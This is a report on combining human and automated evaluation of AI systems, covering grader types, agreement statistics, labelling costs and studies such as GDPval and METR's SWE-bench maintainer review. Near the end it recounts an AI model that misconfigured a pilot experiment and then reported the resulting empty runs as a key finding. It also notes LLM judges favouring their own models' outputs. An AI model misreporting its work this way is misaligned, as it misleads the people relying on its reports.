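# Human and automated evaluation of AI systems: cost, signal and how to combine them

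## What human and automated evaluation are

Evaluating an AI system means measuring how well it does a job, usually by giving it a set of inputs and grading its outputs. Developers use the results to decide whether a change has improved a product, which model to build on, and whether a new version is good enough to release. In human evaluation, people read and grade each output, which is slow and expensive but usually measures something close to what the developers want to know. Automated evaluation uses a program or a second AI model to grade the outputs in minutes and for very little money, but the grades can be wrong in systematic ways that nobody notices until a person checks them.

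Every evaluation, human or automated, has a task, an output and a grader. The task is an input and a statement of what counts as success. The output is the AI system's response, and the grader is the person or program that judges it. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers that Anthropic published in January 2026, also distinguishes between the transcript and the outcome for systems that take actions as well as write text. The transcript is the full record of one run, including outputs, tool calls and intermediate steps, and the outcome is the state of things when the run ends. For example, a grader that reads only the transcript would pass a flight-booking system that says it has booked a flight, even if the database contains no reservation.

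The rest of this report uses one invented example with invented numbers. A company sells a support product that drafts replies to customers, and each draft either passes or fails. The task is a customer's message plus the company's policies, and the output is the draft. A human label, meaning one person's verdict on one output, takes five minutes and costs $5. A label from an AI model acting as the grader costs $0.01, so one human label costs as much as 500 model labels.

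### Three kinds of grader

A code check is a fixed program that tests an output, such as a unit test, a string match or a database lookup. For the support product, a code check could confirm that the order number in a draft exists, or that a refund the draft promises appears in the payments system. Anthropic describes code checks as fast, cheap, objective, reproducible and easy to debug. But they are brittle, because the programmer has to foresee every acceptable form of answer, and a valid answer in any other form fails. Anthropic describes a benchmark whose check expected "96.124991…" and penalised "96.12". Code checks also lack nuance, so they are little help in deciding whether a reply would calm an angry customer or annoy them further.

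An LLM judge is a language model that developers have prompted or trained to grade the outputs of an AI system. It typically receives the customer's message, the draft and a rubric (a written set of grading criteria), and returns a verdict, often with an explanation. Anthropic describes such judges as flexible, scalable, and able to capture some nuance and handle open-ended tasks with free-form answers. But they cost more than code, they are non-deterministic (the same draft can pass on one run and fail on the next), and developers have to calibrate them against human graders before relying on their accuracy. They also have biases, such as favoring long answers, that can skew a whole set of scores.

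The third option is human graders, who range from crowd workers to subject specialists. Anthropic describes their verdicts as "gold standard" quality, close to the judgement of expert users, and recommends them for calibrating LLM judges. Human graders are slow and expensive, and the work often needs more experts than a company can easily find. They also disagree with one another, so somebody has to reconcile their verdicts.

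One task can use several of these graders. In Anthropic's example of a support evaluation, a frustrated customer wants a refund. Code checks whether the system verified the customer's identity, whether the refund went through and whether the conversation took no more than ten turns. An LLM judge grades whether the reply showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly. Anthropic generally advises using code where possible, an LLM judge where code is not enough, and people judiciously, to validate the rest.

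Automated evaluation uses code checks or an LLM judge, rather than a person, to grade each output. People still choose the tasks and write the rubric, and they should check a sample of the verdicts.

### What "signal" means

A grader's verdicts are worth paying for only if they carry signal, a loose term for at least three separate properties of a score.

One question is whether the score measures what the team cares about. Psychologists call this construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines it for AI benchmarks as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the thing it is supposed to measure. Even if a grader rated the politeness of support drafts perfectly, the company would still not know whether customers got their problems solved. For the paper, 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks, and only 53.4% of the benchmark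 papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured its intended target.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, want evaluators to borrow from the social sciences because those fields have long measured things that nobody can observe directly. Their framework separates conceptual debates (what is a good reply?) from operational ones (does this rubric capture it?). This separation is useful because a team that has never agreed on what a good reply is cannot solve that problem with a better judge.

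NAAIMES observes in its *Best Practice* (2026) that deciding to automate an evaluation pulls evaluators towards measuring what machines can score easily, and so towards proxies for the quality they care about. (NAAIMES is an international network through which ten governments and blocs, including the United States, the European Union and Japan, work on AI measurement.) For example, a program can easily check that a draft links to the right policy page, but the company probably cares more about whether the customer will have to write in again, which is much harder to score. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, says that automated benchmarks "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives", but that they can be useful when time, expertise or money is short.

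The other two properties concern error. Bias is error in one direction that does not shrink as more outputs are graded. An LLM judge that passes courteous drafts that misstate the refund deadline will keep passing them however many drafts it grades. Human reviewers can be biased too, for instance if the same lenient supervisor trained them all.

Sampling error comes from grading only some of the outputs, and it shrinks as more are graded. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions. The score is then an estimate and needs a standard error, which measures how far such estimates typically land from the true value. For a pass rate p measured on n independent outputs, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. If the true pass rate is one half, the standard error is 5 percentage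 points with 100 outputs and half a point with 10,000.

The error can be large enough to reverse a ranking. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such calculations, two runs of one model on the same evaluation can differ by more than the published gap between rival models. The paper also reanalyses a public comparison and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 16% of benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of most benchmark papers cannot tell whether a difference in scores is larger than the error.

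Collecting more labels reduces sampling error but not bias, which is easy to overlook. If a system gets exactly half its outputs right and a lenient judge passes 60% of them, ten thousand judge labels will put the pass rate at 60%, give or take a point, when the true figure is 50%. An undated page of Anthropic's developer documentation recommends many questions with slightly weaker automated grading over fewer questions that people grade by hand. That is good advice if the grader's errors are random noise, but if the grader is biased, adding questions only narrows the margin of error around a wrong estimate.

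### Testing the grader, and Cohen's kappa

A judge's scores alone don't show whether the judge is lenient, so someone has to test it. Meta-evaluation means testing an evaluation itself, including its tasks, its graders and the meaning of its scores. The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that, for LLM judges, this typically means comparing their judgements with human ones and testing for bias and robustness.

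Such a comparison needs a measure of agreement, and the obvious one, the share of outputs on which two graders give the same verdict, flatters them. Two people who toss coins will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It equals 1 when two graders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance predicts, and it can fall below 0. Suppose two reviewers at the support company each grade the same 100 drafts, with these results:

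| | Reviewer B passes | Reviewer B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A passes | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Reviewer A fails | 7 | 43 | 50 |
| Total | 52 | 48 | 100 |

They agree on 45 + 43 = 88 drafts, so observed agreement is 0.88. Chance agreement is how often they would agree if each reviewer kept the same overall pass rate but gave verdicts without reading the drafts. Reviewer A passes 50% of drafts and Reviewer B passes 52%, so both would pass a draft 0.50 × 0.52 = 0.26 of the time and both would fail it 0.50 × 0.48 = 0.24 of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.26 + 0.24 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.88 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.76.

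A kappa of 0.76 counts as "substantial" on a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977 and many papers still use. Landis and Koch gave no evidence for their cutoffs, so the label deserves little weight. Kappa also depends heavily on how common passes are. Two graders who both pass 86 outputs, both fail 2 and disagree on the other 12, with each passing 6, also agree 88% of the time. But because nearly everything passes, chance agreement is about 0.85 and kappa is only about 0.18. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* lists this sensitivity among kappa's drawbacks, along with its restriction to two raters, and cautions against comparing kappa values across studies.

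### Why human labels are the reference, and where that breaks down

Human judgment is most suitable as the standard when the team wants to measure human opinion. If the company wants to know whether customers will find a reply helpful, a person's reaction is at least a small sample of the opinions it wants to measure. Human judgment is less suitable as the standard for matters of fact. For example, the payments database is more reliable than a reviewer's belief that a refund went through, so the code check should overrule the reviewer.

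Even on matters of opinion, there may be no single "human label". *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "ground-truth illusion" for pooling conflicting ratings into one value and treating it as the only correct answer. The paper reanalyses three sets of human ratings from software engineering. In one, six people rated 400 commit messages (programmers' short descriptions of code changes) from 0 to 4. All six gave the same score to only 8.5% of the messages for how well they captured what had changed, and to 21% for how well they explained why. On nearly half the messages, the highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart. A judge that departs from the median on one of those messages may agree with a reasonable minority of the raters.

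Discarding the disputed cases leaves an easier set, which inflates a model's measured accuracy. *Jawboning the Fed* (2026), an economics paper, uses language models to classify texts about US monetary policy. Three people independently labelled a sample of 250 texts using the same written instructions. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.50 on Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's but works for more than two raters. The researchers dropped the ten texts to which the raters gave three different labels, and used the majority label for the other 240. They describe that label as the best available proxy for the true classification and explicitly not as ground truth. They also acknowledge that dropping the texts without a majority inflates their accuracy figures.

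*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) points out that an LLM judge can reproduce human scores and still differ from people in which outputs are hard for it to rate. The usual agreement figures contain little information about this difference. There is still no better general reference than human labels, so using them as the standard is a reasonable convention for the support company, provided it remembers that its reviewers' verdicts are measurements with their own errors.

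### From word overlap to LLM judges

The convention predates current language models. In 2002 Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM published BLEU, a score for machine translation, because human evaluation of translations was expensive and could take months. BLEU is a code check that counts how many of the short word sequences in a machine's translation also occur in reference translations by people, and penalises output that is too short. Papineni and colleagues defended it by showing that its scores tracked human ratings of the same translations. ROUGE, a similar score for summaries, followed in 2004. This approach works tolerably where good answers resemble one another, but fails where they can be worded very differently. For example, "You have until Friday to send the shoes back" and "We accept returns through the end of this week" could both be correct replies to a customer, and they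 share almost no words.

Chatbots made that failure hard to ignore, since most questions people ask them have no single reference answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of using a strong language model as the grader instead. The researchers wrote 80 two-turn questions, collected answers from six models, and had 58 people, mostly graduate students, choose between pairs of answers, for about 3,000 votes. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, chose between the same pairs. It agreed with the human voters 85% of the time when ties were excluded, and the voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. When a voter's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the voter GPT-4's reasoning. Voters judged it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing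 to change their own choice in 34%, which is some evidence that human labels are not entirely firm either.

That result did a lot to establish LLM judges, but it covers only comparisons between chatbots of 2023, which often differed widely in quality. GPT-4's agreement with people ranged from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. He and colleagues found less favourable results in their software data. They measured how well each human rater matched the median of the others and used the result as the bar for the judge. The best judge from each of the three original studies fell below that bar overall, and substituting newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) brought no consistent improvement.

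Researchers have adopted LLM judges far faster than they have validated them. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from major conferences between 2020 and 2025. LLM judges appeared in fewer than 1% of papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, but only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly validated an LLM judge against human judgments. Use of human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the whole period. Most of the machine translation papers (81.5%) still reported BLEU, whose inventors published a comparison with human ratings when they introduced the metric.

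## What each kind of evaluation costs and what it buys

The rapid switch to LLM judges is probably due in large part to price. In the running example, $5 buys either one human label or 500 judge labels. Real prices vary far more than this example suggests, and the quoted price of a label, human or automated, excludes much of what a team ends up paying.

### What human labels cost

The cost of a human label is mostly the labeller's time multiplied by their hourly wage. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), crowd workers on Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants, labelled 5,000 TikTok comments for hate speech at £9 an hour. They took under 20 seconds per comment on average, so a label cost about 8 cents. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers made 3,069 judgements of AI outputs, spending roughly five minutes on each. The researchers valued the lawyers' time at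 $125 to $1,000 an hour, for a total of $48,500, or about $16 per judgement. Labels from some other specialists cost even more. *Metric Match* (2026) puts the cost of oncologists at up to $500 an hour, on labelling tasks that can take several hours.

Human labelling costs more than the labellers' wages. The TikTok researchers spent about £312: £162 on the main labelling session, £72 on a test and a pilot, and £78 on Prolific's fee.

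Some of the labels may also turn out to be unusable. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowd workers decided whether "they" in a text was singular or plural, at a nominal $40.98 per 100 examples. The researchers had to pay everyone but kept only some workers' answers, so 100 usable examples cost $93.33. Local students whom they had recruited carefully cost $68.75 per 100, which looked like the expensive option and turned out to be the cheaper one. (Dividing the nominal price by the number of correct answers puts the crowd ahead again, at $59.82 against $85.13.)

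Recruiting and training experts costs money before any grading begins. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) needed experts from 44 occupations for *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of AI models on professional work. They required at least four years' experience, put people through an interview and training, and accepted about one applicant in ten. They paid at least $40 an hour, including for the training.

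Collecting human labels also takes time. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), crowd workers finished within two days, while students working for course credit took several weeks. Both are too slow for a team that wants to test a change every day.

Finally, someone has to settle disagreements between reviewers. For *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that write research reports, ten PhD-level annotators checked reports against rubric items. Each of the 3,695 report-item pairs received two independent labels, 7,390 in total, and a third annotator decided the cases where they differed. If the support company did the same and its two reviewers agreed on 88% of drafts, a third would have to review the other 12%. Each draft would then cost $10.60 on average instead of $5, not counting any time spent on discussion.

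### What automated labels cost

Model calls are usually very cheap. In *FLOWSTEP* (Huang, Lin and Kashiwa, 2026), five models judged 350 AI-generated scripts for building and testing software. Judging all 350 cost between $0.07 and $1.41, depending on the model. The cheapest judge, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, reached the highest agreement with human labels, 0.70 on Krippendorff's alpha (a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa). The most expensive, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 0.66 at best, and the two human annotators agreed with each other at 0.82. ROUGE, a word-overlap score from 2004, had a correlation of 0.69 with the human labels, compared with 0.70 for the best judge.

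The price of a call depends on the model and on how much text it reads and writes. GPT-5.2 labelled TikTok comments for about a tenth of a cent each. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* estimates that GPT-5.2 Pro costs about $0.36 per example, assuming 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) each. That is not far below the £0.41 the researchers paid for three crowd labels on the same kind of example. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares three LLM judges with a small "decision model" that grades 1,000 items for about a cent. On one set of 406 items, the LLM judges took about two to twenty minutes.

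| Source | What the grader read | Human price | Model price |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* | A TikTok comment | $0.08 | $0.001 |
| *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* | A short text | £0.41 for three labels | $0.0025 (self-hosted, upper bound) to $0.36 |
| *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* | A pronoun in context | $0.41, or $0.93 if usable | – |
| Huang and colleagues | A script | – | $0.0002 to $0.004 |
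| *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* | An answer and one criterion | – | $0.0004 to $0.004 (LLM judges) |
| *DRBench Pro* | A long research report | – | $0.27 |
| *JudgmentBench* | Outputs for lawyers to assess | About $16 | – |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Professional work with reference files | $86 for a first review | – |

These prices leave out building the grader, which often costs more than running it. At the support company's rate, 100,000 judge labels cost $1,000, less than many companies pay an engineer for a week. Code checks cost almost nothing to run, but a programmer has to write each one and fix it when the product changes. A judge needs a rubric, and people have to label some outputs so that the team can test the judge. Trained experts wrote the rubrics for GDPval's automated grader, and a second expert from the relevant occupation reviewed them. The researchers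 then used a model to refine the rubrics, and an expert checked every revision.

A grader needs maintenance for as long as the team uses it. Artificial Analysis, a company that independently tests AI models, reports in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* that it revised its legal benchmark with new data, a three-judge panel and a check for invented facts, and that the new scores are not comparable with the old ones. A team that replaces its judge in this way has to regrade its old outputs or give up comparing new outputs with them.

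### GDPval's experts and its automated grader

GDPval shows how much expert work human evaluation can take when the outputs are long. Patwardhan and colleagues collected 1,320 tasks that professionals such as lawyers, nurses and engineers based on their real work. They published 220 of the tasks, which take a professional nearly seven hours each on average, and evaluated seven models on them. Experts in the relevant occupation read each request and its reference files, ranked unlabelled work by models and by a human professional, and explained their rankings. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally identified itself by name.

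Each comparison took over an hour on average. Every model attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, which makes nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 per model. The first time an expert graded a task, it took 109 minutes on average, worth $86 at median wages. At that rate, the total would have been about $170,000 per model and $1.2 million for all seven. The true cost could be lower, because later comparisons on the same task presumably went faster, or higher, because experts with this much experience usually earn more than the median.

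Those 1,980 comparisons give a less precise estimate than 1,980 independent ones would, because they cover only 220 tasks. If the nine verdicts on a task always matched, eight of them would add nothing to the estimate. In practice they differ, so the extra verdicts help, but a team that wants a more precise score should generally add tasks before adding graders.

For that money, OpenAI got scores and the experts' written reasons for their judgments. Claude Opus 4.1 was the best of the seven models, matching or beating the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons. (A 2026 poster on *GDPval* gives about 74% for the best newer model.) The experts' reasons showed that models lost most often because they had not fully followed the instructions. Other experts then re-examined the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. They rated about 29% of its failures as bad or catastrophic (about 3% were catastrophic),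 and in 23% of cases they thought GPT-5's work was actually better.

OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5. It receives the request, the reference files, two pieces of work and a rubric, and picks the better piece. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The gap is small, but a comparison counts as half an agreement when one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner, so a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%.

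Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts and do not consider the grader "a full substitute" for them. They excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader has no internet access, can run only Python, lacks some fonts and handles sounds other than speech poorly. It also agreed less with experts on the work of OpenAI's stronger models, which fits other evidence that models favour their own outputs. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work is easy to tell apart from a professional's. The grader is therefore least reliable for a company choosing between two strong models, one of them OpenAI's.

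Artificial Analysis has since automated the grading of the same 220 tasks in a different way. Each model does each task once, and one of three LLM judges (from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic) compares its work with another model's. The results are turned into Elo ratings, the relative scores used in chess. In November 2026, the top three models on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* scored 1866, 1857 and 1856, each with a margin of about 26 points either way, so their order means little. These margins cover only sampling error, not any bias the judges share. But the judges have less to decide than in OpenAI's design, because they only compare models with one another, not with professionals.

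### What precision costs

The support company mostly wants to know whether a new version of its product is better than the old one. Suppose the old version truly passes 50% of the time and the new one 55%. How many labels the company needs depends on how often it is willing to miss that difference. Power is the chance that a test detects a real difference, and the usual target is 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when the versions are equally good. The number of labels per version is then

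n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.8416 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.8416 from the 80% power. For 50% and 55%, n is about 1,565. Both versions together need 3,130 human labels, which take about 260 hours and cost $15,650. Five reviewers who did nothing else would need six and a half working days.

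| True pass rates | Labels per version | Human time, both versions | Human cost | Same number of judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 388 | 65 hours | $3,880 | $8 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,565 | 260 hours | $15,650 | $31 |
| 50% and 52% | about 9,800 | 1,630 hours | $98,000 | $196 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many labels. Many changes to a mature product improve it by only a point or two, so testing each change with human labels alone is usually too expensive.

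The company can save a lot by running both versions on the same customer messages. The formula assumes separate messages for each version, so some of the difference in scores comes from one version drawing easier customers. With shared messages, only those where one draft passes and the other fails affect the estimated difference. If that happens on 20% of messages, about 626 messages are enough, which takes 1,252 labels and costs $6,260. The saving depends on how often the verdicts differ, which the company can estimate from a small pilot.

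### Bias against sampling error

The last column of the table is misleading if a judge label is worth less than a human one. Mean squared error, the average squared distance between an estimate and the truth, puts the two on the same scale. It equals the squared bias plus the variance (the square of the standard error).

The lenient judge passes 60% of drafts when only half are good. With unlimited judge labels, only this bias remains, so the mean squared error of the estimated pass rate is 0.10² = 0.01. If human reviewers are unbiased, the mean squared error with n human labels is 0.5 × 0.5/n = 0.25/n, which equals 0.01 when n is 25. So 25 human labels, which take about two hours and cost $125, estimate the pass rate as accurately as unlimited judge labels.

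On a tiny budget, the judge is still the better choice. For $5, the company gets 500 judge labels and a typical error of about 10 points, while the same money buys one human label, which gives almost no information about the pass rate.

The judge is much more useful for comparing two versions than for estimating the pass rate of one. Suppose the true pass rate is 50% for the old version and 60% for the new one, and the judge passes 60% and 66% of their drafts. It overestimates the old version's rate by 10 points and the new version's by 6, but much of the error cancels in the subtraction. The judge estimates an improvement of 6 points when the true improvement is 10, so its error is 4 points and its squared error is 0.0016. With human labels on separate messages, the variance of the difference is (0.25 + 0.24)/n, where n is the number of labels per version, so matching 0.0016 takes about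 306 labels per version. That is 612 labels in all, or $3,060, compared with $125 for enough human labels to match the judge's estimate of a single pass rate.

If the company only wants to know which version is better, the judge does even better. It needs about 1,016 labels per version for 80% power, compared with 388 from people, because it has to detect a gap of 6 points instead of 10. But the judge's labels cost about $20, and the human labels cost $3,880.

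A cheap judge is therefore far better at comparing versions than at estimating a version's true pass rate, provided it passes the same share of bad drafts and fails the same share of good ones, whichever version wrote them. This condition can easily fail. Suppose the developers change only the tone, so that drafts become more courteous but no more accurate, and the true pass rate stays at 50%. A judge that favors courteous drafts might pass 60% of the old drafts and 66% of the new ones. The company would see the same 6-point gain as before, even though the true pass rate had not changed, and collecting more judge labels would only make the gain look more certain.

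The condition also fails if the judge changes between versions. Artificial Analysis avoids this in its business-task benchmark by using one fixed judge for each rubric check, so the judge's errors on that check apply to every model. This doesn't help when a judge treats some models differently from others, as GDPval's grader may do with OpenAI's.

### Does volume beat quality?

Anthropic still advises preferring many questions with slightly weaker automated grading. As of 24 November 2026, its *Define success criteria and build evaluations* includes the principle "Prioritize volume over quality", worded as in the 2025 version. Its advice on human grading is "Avoid if possible".

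When estimating a system's pass rate, the choice between an automated judge and human reviewers depends on the judge's bias and the budget. Near a 50% pass rate, a judge with bias b is about as accurate as 0.25/b² human labels. That is 25 labels for a bias of 10 points, 100 for 5 points and 2,500 for 1 point. At $5 per label, a company with $500 to spend should use the judge if its bias is under 5 points and human reviewers if it is larger. A judge described as "slightly" weaker than people could have a bias above or below 5 points, and a team that has never compared its judge with people does not know which.

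Random mistakes by the judge can also bias the pass rate. If the true pass rate is 80% and the judge gets a random 10% of its verdicts wrong, the measured pass rate would be 74%, because the judge would wrongly fail more good drafts than it would wrongly pass bad ones.

The advice works well for code checks with one right answer, where bias can be close to zero. It also works for comparing versions that the grader treats alike, since detecting a difference of a few points takes thousands of labels. Finding rare failures also takes a large sample, whatever the grader. If 1% of customer messages trigger a dangerous reply, 25 drafts have only about a 22% chance of including one, while 10,000 drafts would include about 100. One of Anthropic's example targets is for a content filter to flag fewer than 0.1% of 10,000 outputs as toxic. People would need over 800 hours to grade that many at the support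 company's pace. But a grader that wrongly flagged just 1% of harmless outputs would raise about 100 false alarms, ten times the permitted total, so measuring performance against such a target requires a very accurate grader as well as a large sample.

The advice is poor for absolute thresholds, such as a rule to release a version only if 90% of its drafts are good. It is also risky when the two systems differ in something the judge may reward regardless of quality, such as length, tone or the model that wrote the text. Anthropic says in a comment in its sample code that it is generally best to grade with a different model from the one that produced the output, although the sample uses Claude Opus 5.5 for both.

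Elsewhere in the same documentation, Anthropic supplies the missing condition by telling developers to test an LLM grader's reliability before scaling up. For subjective qualities like empathy, that test needs human labels, so "Avoid if possible" cannot mean avoiding them altogether. According to Anthropic's guide to evaluating agents, Descript, which makes video-editing software, kept people involved when it moved from manual grading to LLM judges. Its product team set the criteria, and the company periodically calibrated the judges against human grading.

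## Where automated scores and human verdicts differ

A team that wants to use human graders sparingly needs to know which qualities its automated graders miss. The most direct way to find out is to grade the same work both ways and examine where the verdicts differ. Software is a good field for this because programmers already run automated tests and have colleagues review changes before they go into the product.

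### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects. An AI system receives a project's code and a description of the problem, and writes a change to fix it. The change passes if the code then passes a set of tests that came with the original human fix. A score of 60% means that the system's changes passed the tests for 60% of the problems, not necessarily that it can resolve 60% of such problems. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of whether the people who run these projects would also consider the problems resolved.

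METR recruited four active maintainers, who decide which changes their projects accept. Two came from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (which generates documentation) and one from pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, covering 95 of the benchmark's problems. The oldest model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers used GitHub, where they normally review code, and either accepted each change or asked for revisions and gave their main reason. METR did not tell them who or what had written a change, though they may sometimes have guessed from the style.

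The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged into the code. They accepted only 68% of these.

METR therefore treats 68% as the score that ordinary, acceptable human work would get from these reviewers, and divides every model's acceptance rate by it. For example, if the tests pass 60% of a model's changes and the maintainers accept 34%, the adjusted acceptance rate is 34/68, or 50%. The test score stays at 60% because all the human changes passed the tests, so its baseline is 100%. The adjustment shrinks the gap between the two scores from 26 points to 10.

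In METR's actual data, the gap averaged 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 points after it, with a standard error of 2.7. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even allowing for noise in their decisions.

Dividing by 68% gives the right adjustment if the maintainers reject about a third of good changes at random and never accept a bad one. If they also accept some bad changes, the models' true rates are lower than the adjusted ones. The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes. The usual formula gives a 95% range of about 55% to 81%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The main result still holds across that range, since the average gap would be about 16 points with a baseline of 55% and about 30 points with a baseline of 81%.

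Maintainers' fussiness about the last details cannot explain most of the gap. METR also asked them how close each change was to being mergeable. They put the human changes at 90% of the way on average, so many of the human changes they rejected probably needed only finishing touches. But when METR recounted, passing any change rated more than 80% of the way there, the results were very similar.

### Why the maintainers said no

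The maintainers chose among three main reasons when they rejected a change. The mildest was poor code quality, meaning that the change worked but was verbose, badly styled or inconsistent with the project's conventions. Another was that the change solved the problem but broke other code. The third was that the change failed at its core function, either because it did not fix the reported problem or because it had bugs of its own. This last reason is a little alarming because the tests are supposed to catch such failures.

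The mix of failures varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more core failures among its passing changes. With Claude Opus 4, many changes that would previously have failed the tests passed them and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

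GPT-5's weakness matters to anyone who uses test scores to choose between models. METR converted its results into "time horizons", the length of task (in human working time) at which a model succeeds half the time. GPT-5 had a longer horizon than Claude Opus 4 by the tests (39 minutes against 35) but a shorter one by the maintainers' verdicts (2 minutes against 4). These estimates are rough, and the order of two such close models could easily be chance, but a reversal like this is to be expected when two systems differ in a quality that the automated grader does not measure. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes by the tests and 8 minutes by the maintainers' verdicts.

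METR's evidence that the gap is growing is weak. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR kept only the models that had led the benchmark at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On the scikit-learn problems, the maintainers' acceptance rate rose faster than the test score.

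Several features of the study could have made the models look worse than they are in practice. Each model had one attempt, while a human developer usually gets comments from a reviewer and tries again. METR suspects that better prompting would fix many of the quality problems, and says it is not claiming that the models can't write mergeable code. The maintainers also worked without the automated tests that normally run during a review, although METR told them that the changes had passed the benchmark's tests. However, METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which could have made the models look better, since missing tests would be grounds for rejection in real life.

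The sample is narrow as well. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, but pytest and Sphinx had one reviewer each, so it's unclear whether pytest has higher standards or a stricter reviewer. The models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, are also old, and maintainers may judge newer models' work more favorably.

An earlier METR study helps to explain what the tests were missing. For METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's own staff then reviewed 15 of the changes, one per task, and found none that a project could merge as it stood. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four came without adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar errors, and one had a fault in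 its core function. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make each of the four mergeable. (The original developers took 1.3 hours on average to do the tasks from scratch.)

Formatting errors don't need a human reviewer, because programmers have had tools for decades that find them in seconds. The benchmark's grader missed them because it wasn't set up to check for them. A gap between automated scores and human verdicts can therefore mean either that the team needs human reviewers to judge a quality or that it needs to add an automated check it forgot to write.

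### Hand-graded office work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has run a similar comparison on work that is harder to test with code. It combines many benchmark scores into a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It also gives models tasks from its staff's work and grades the results by hand to the standard it expects of employees.

In the October round (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), six models each did 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

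The score is the share of rubric items the work satisfies, and 100% means Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. They were also close on the index, at 166 and 169, so in October these two models were at about the same level on both the benchmarks and the hand grading.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models in November, including newer versions of both. None met the employee standard, not even the two that led the index.

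The October scores deserve some caution because they rest on only 11 tasks. Two models' average scores would differ by about 18 points if they did equally well on nine tasks but one satisfied nearly every rubric item on the remaining two and the other satisfied nearly none. The rubric also reflects what one employer wants. Epoch can reasonably grade charts on its house style, but another company might not care about it.

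The averages also don't show how far the work was from usable. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work in the October round if an employee had submitted it. The 65% might also have come largely from the easier rubric items. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

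One of the October failures shows why some of this work is hard to grade automatically. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their token budget (the amount of text they could write) too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A grader that read only the write-up could easily have passed it, since the prose might not have looked wrong. To catch the mistake, a reader has to ask why so many runs returned nothing and then check the setup.

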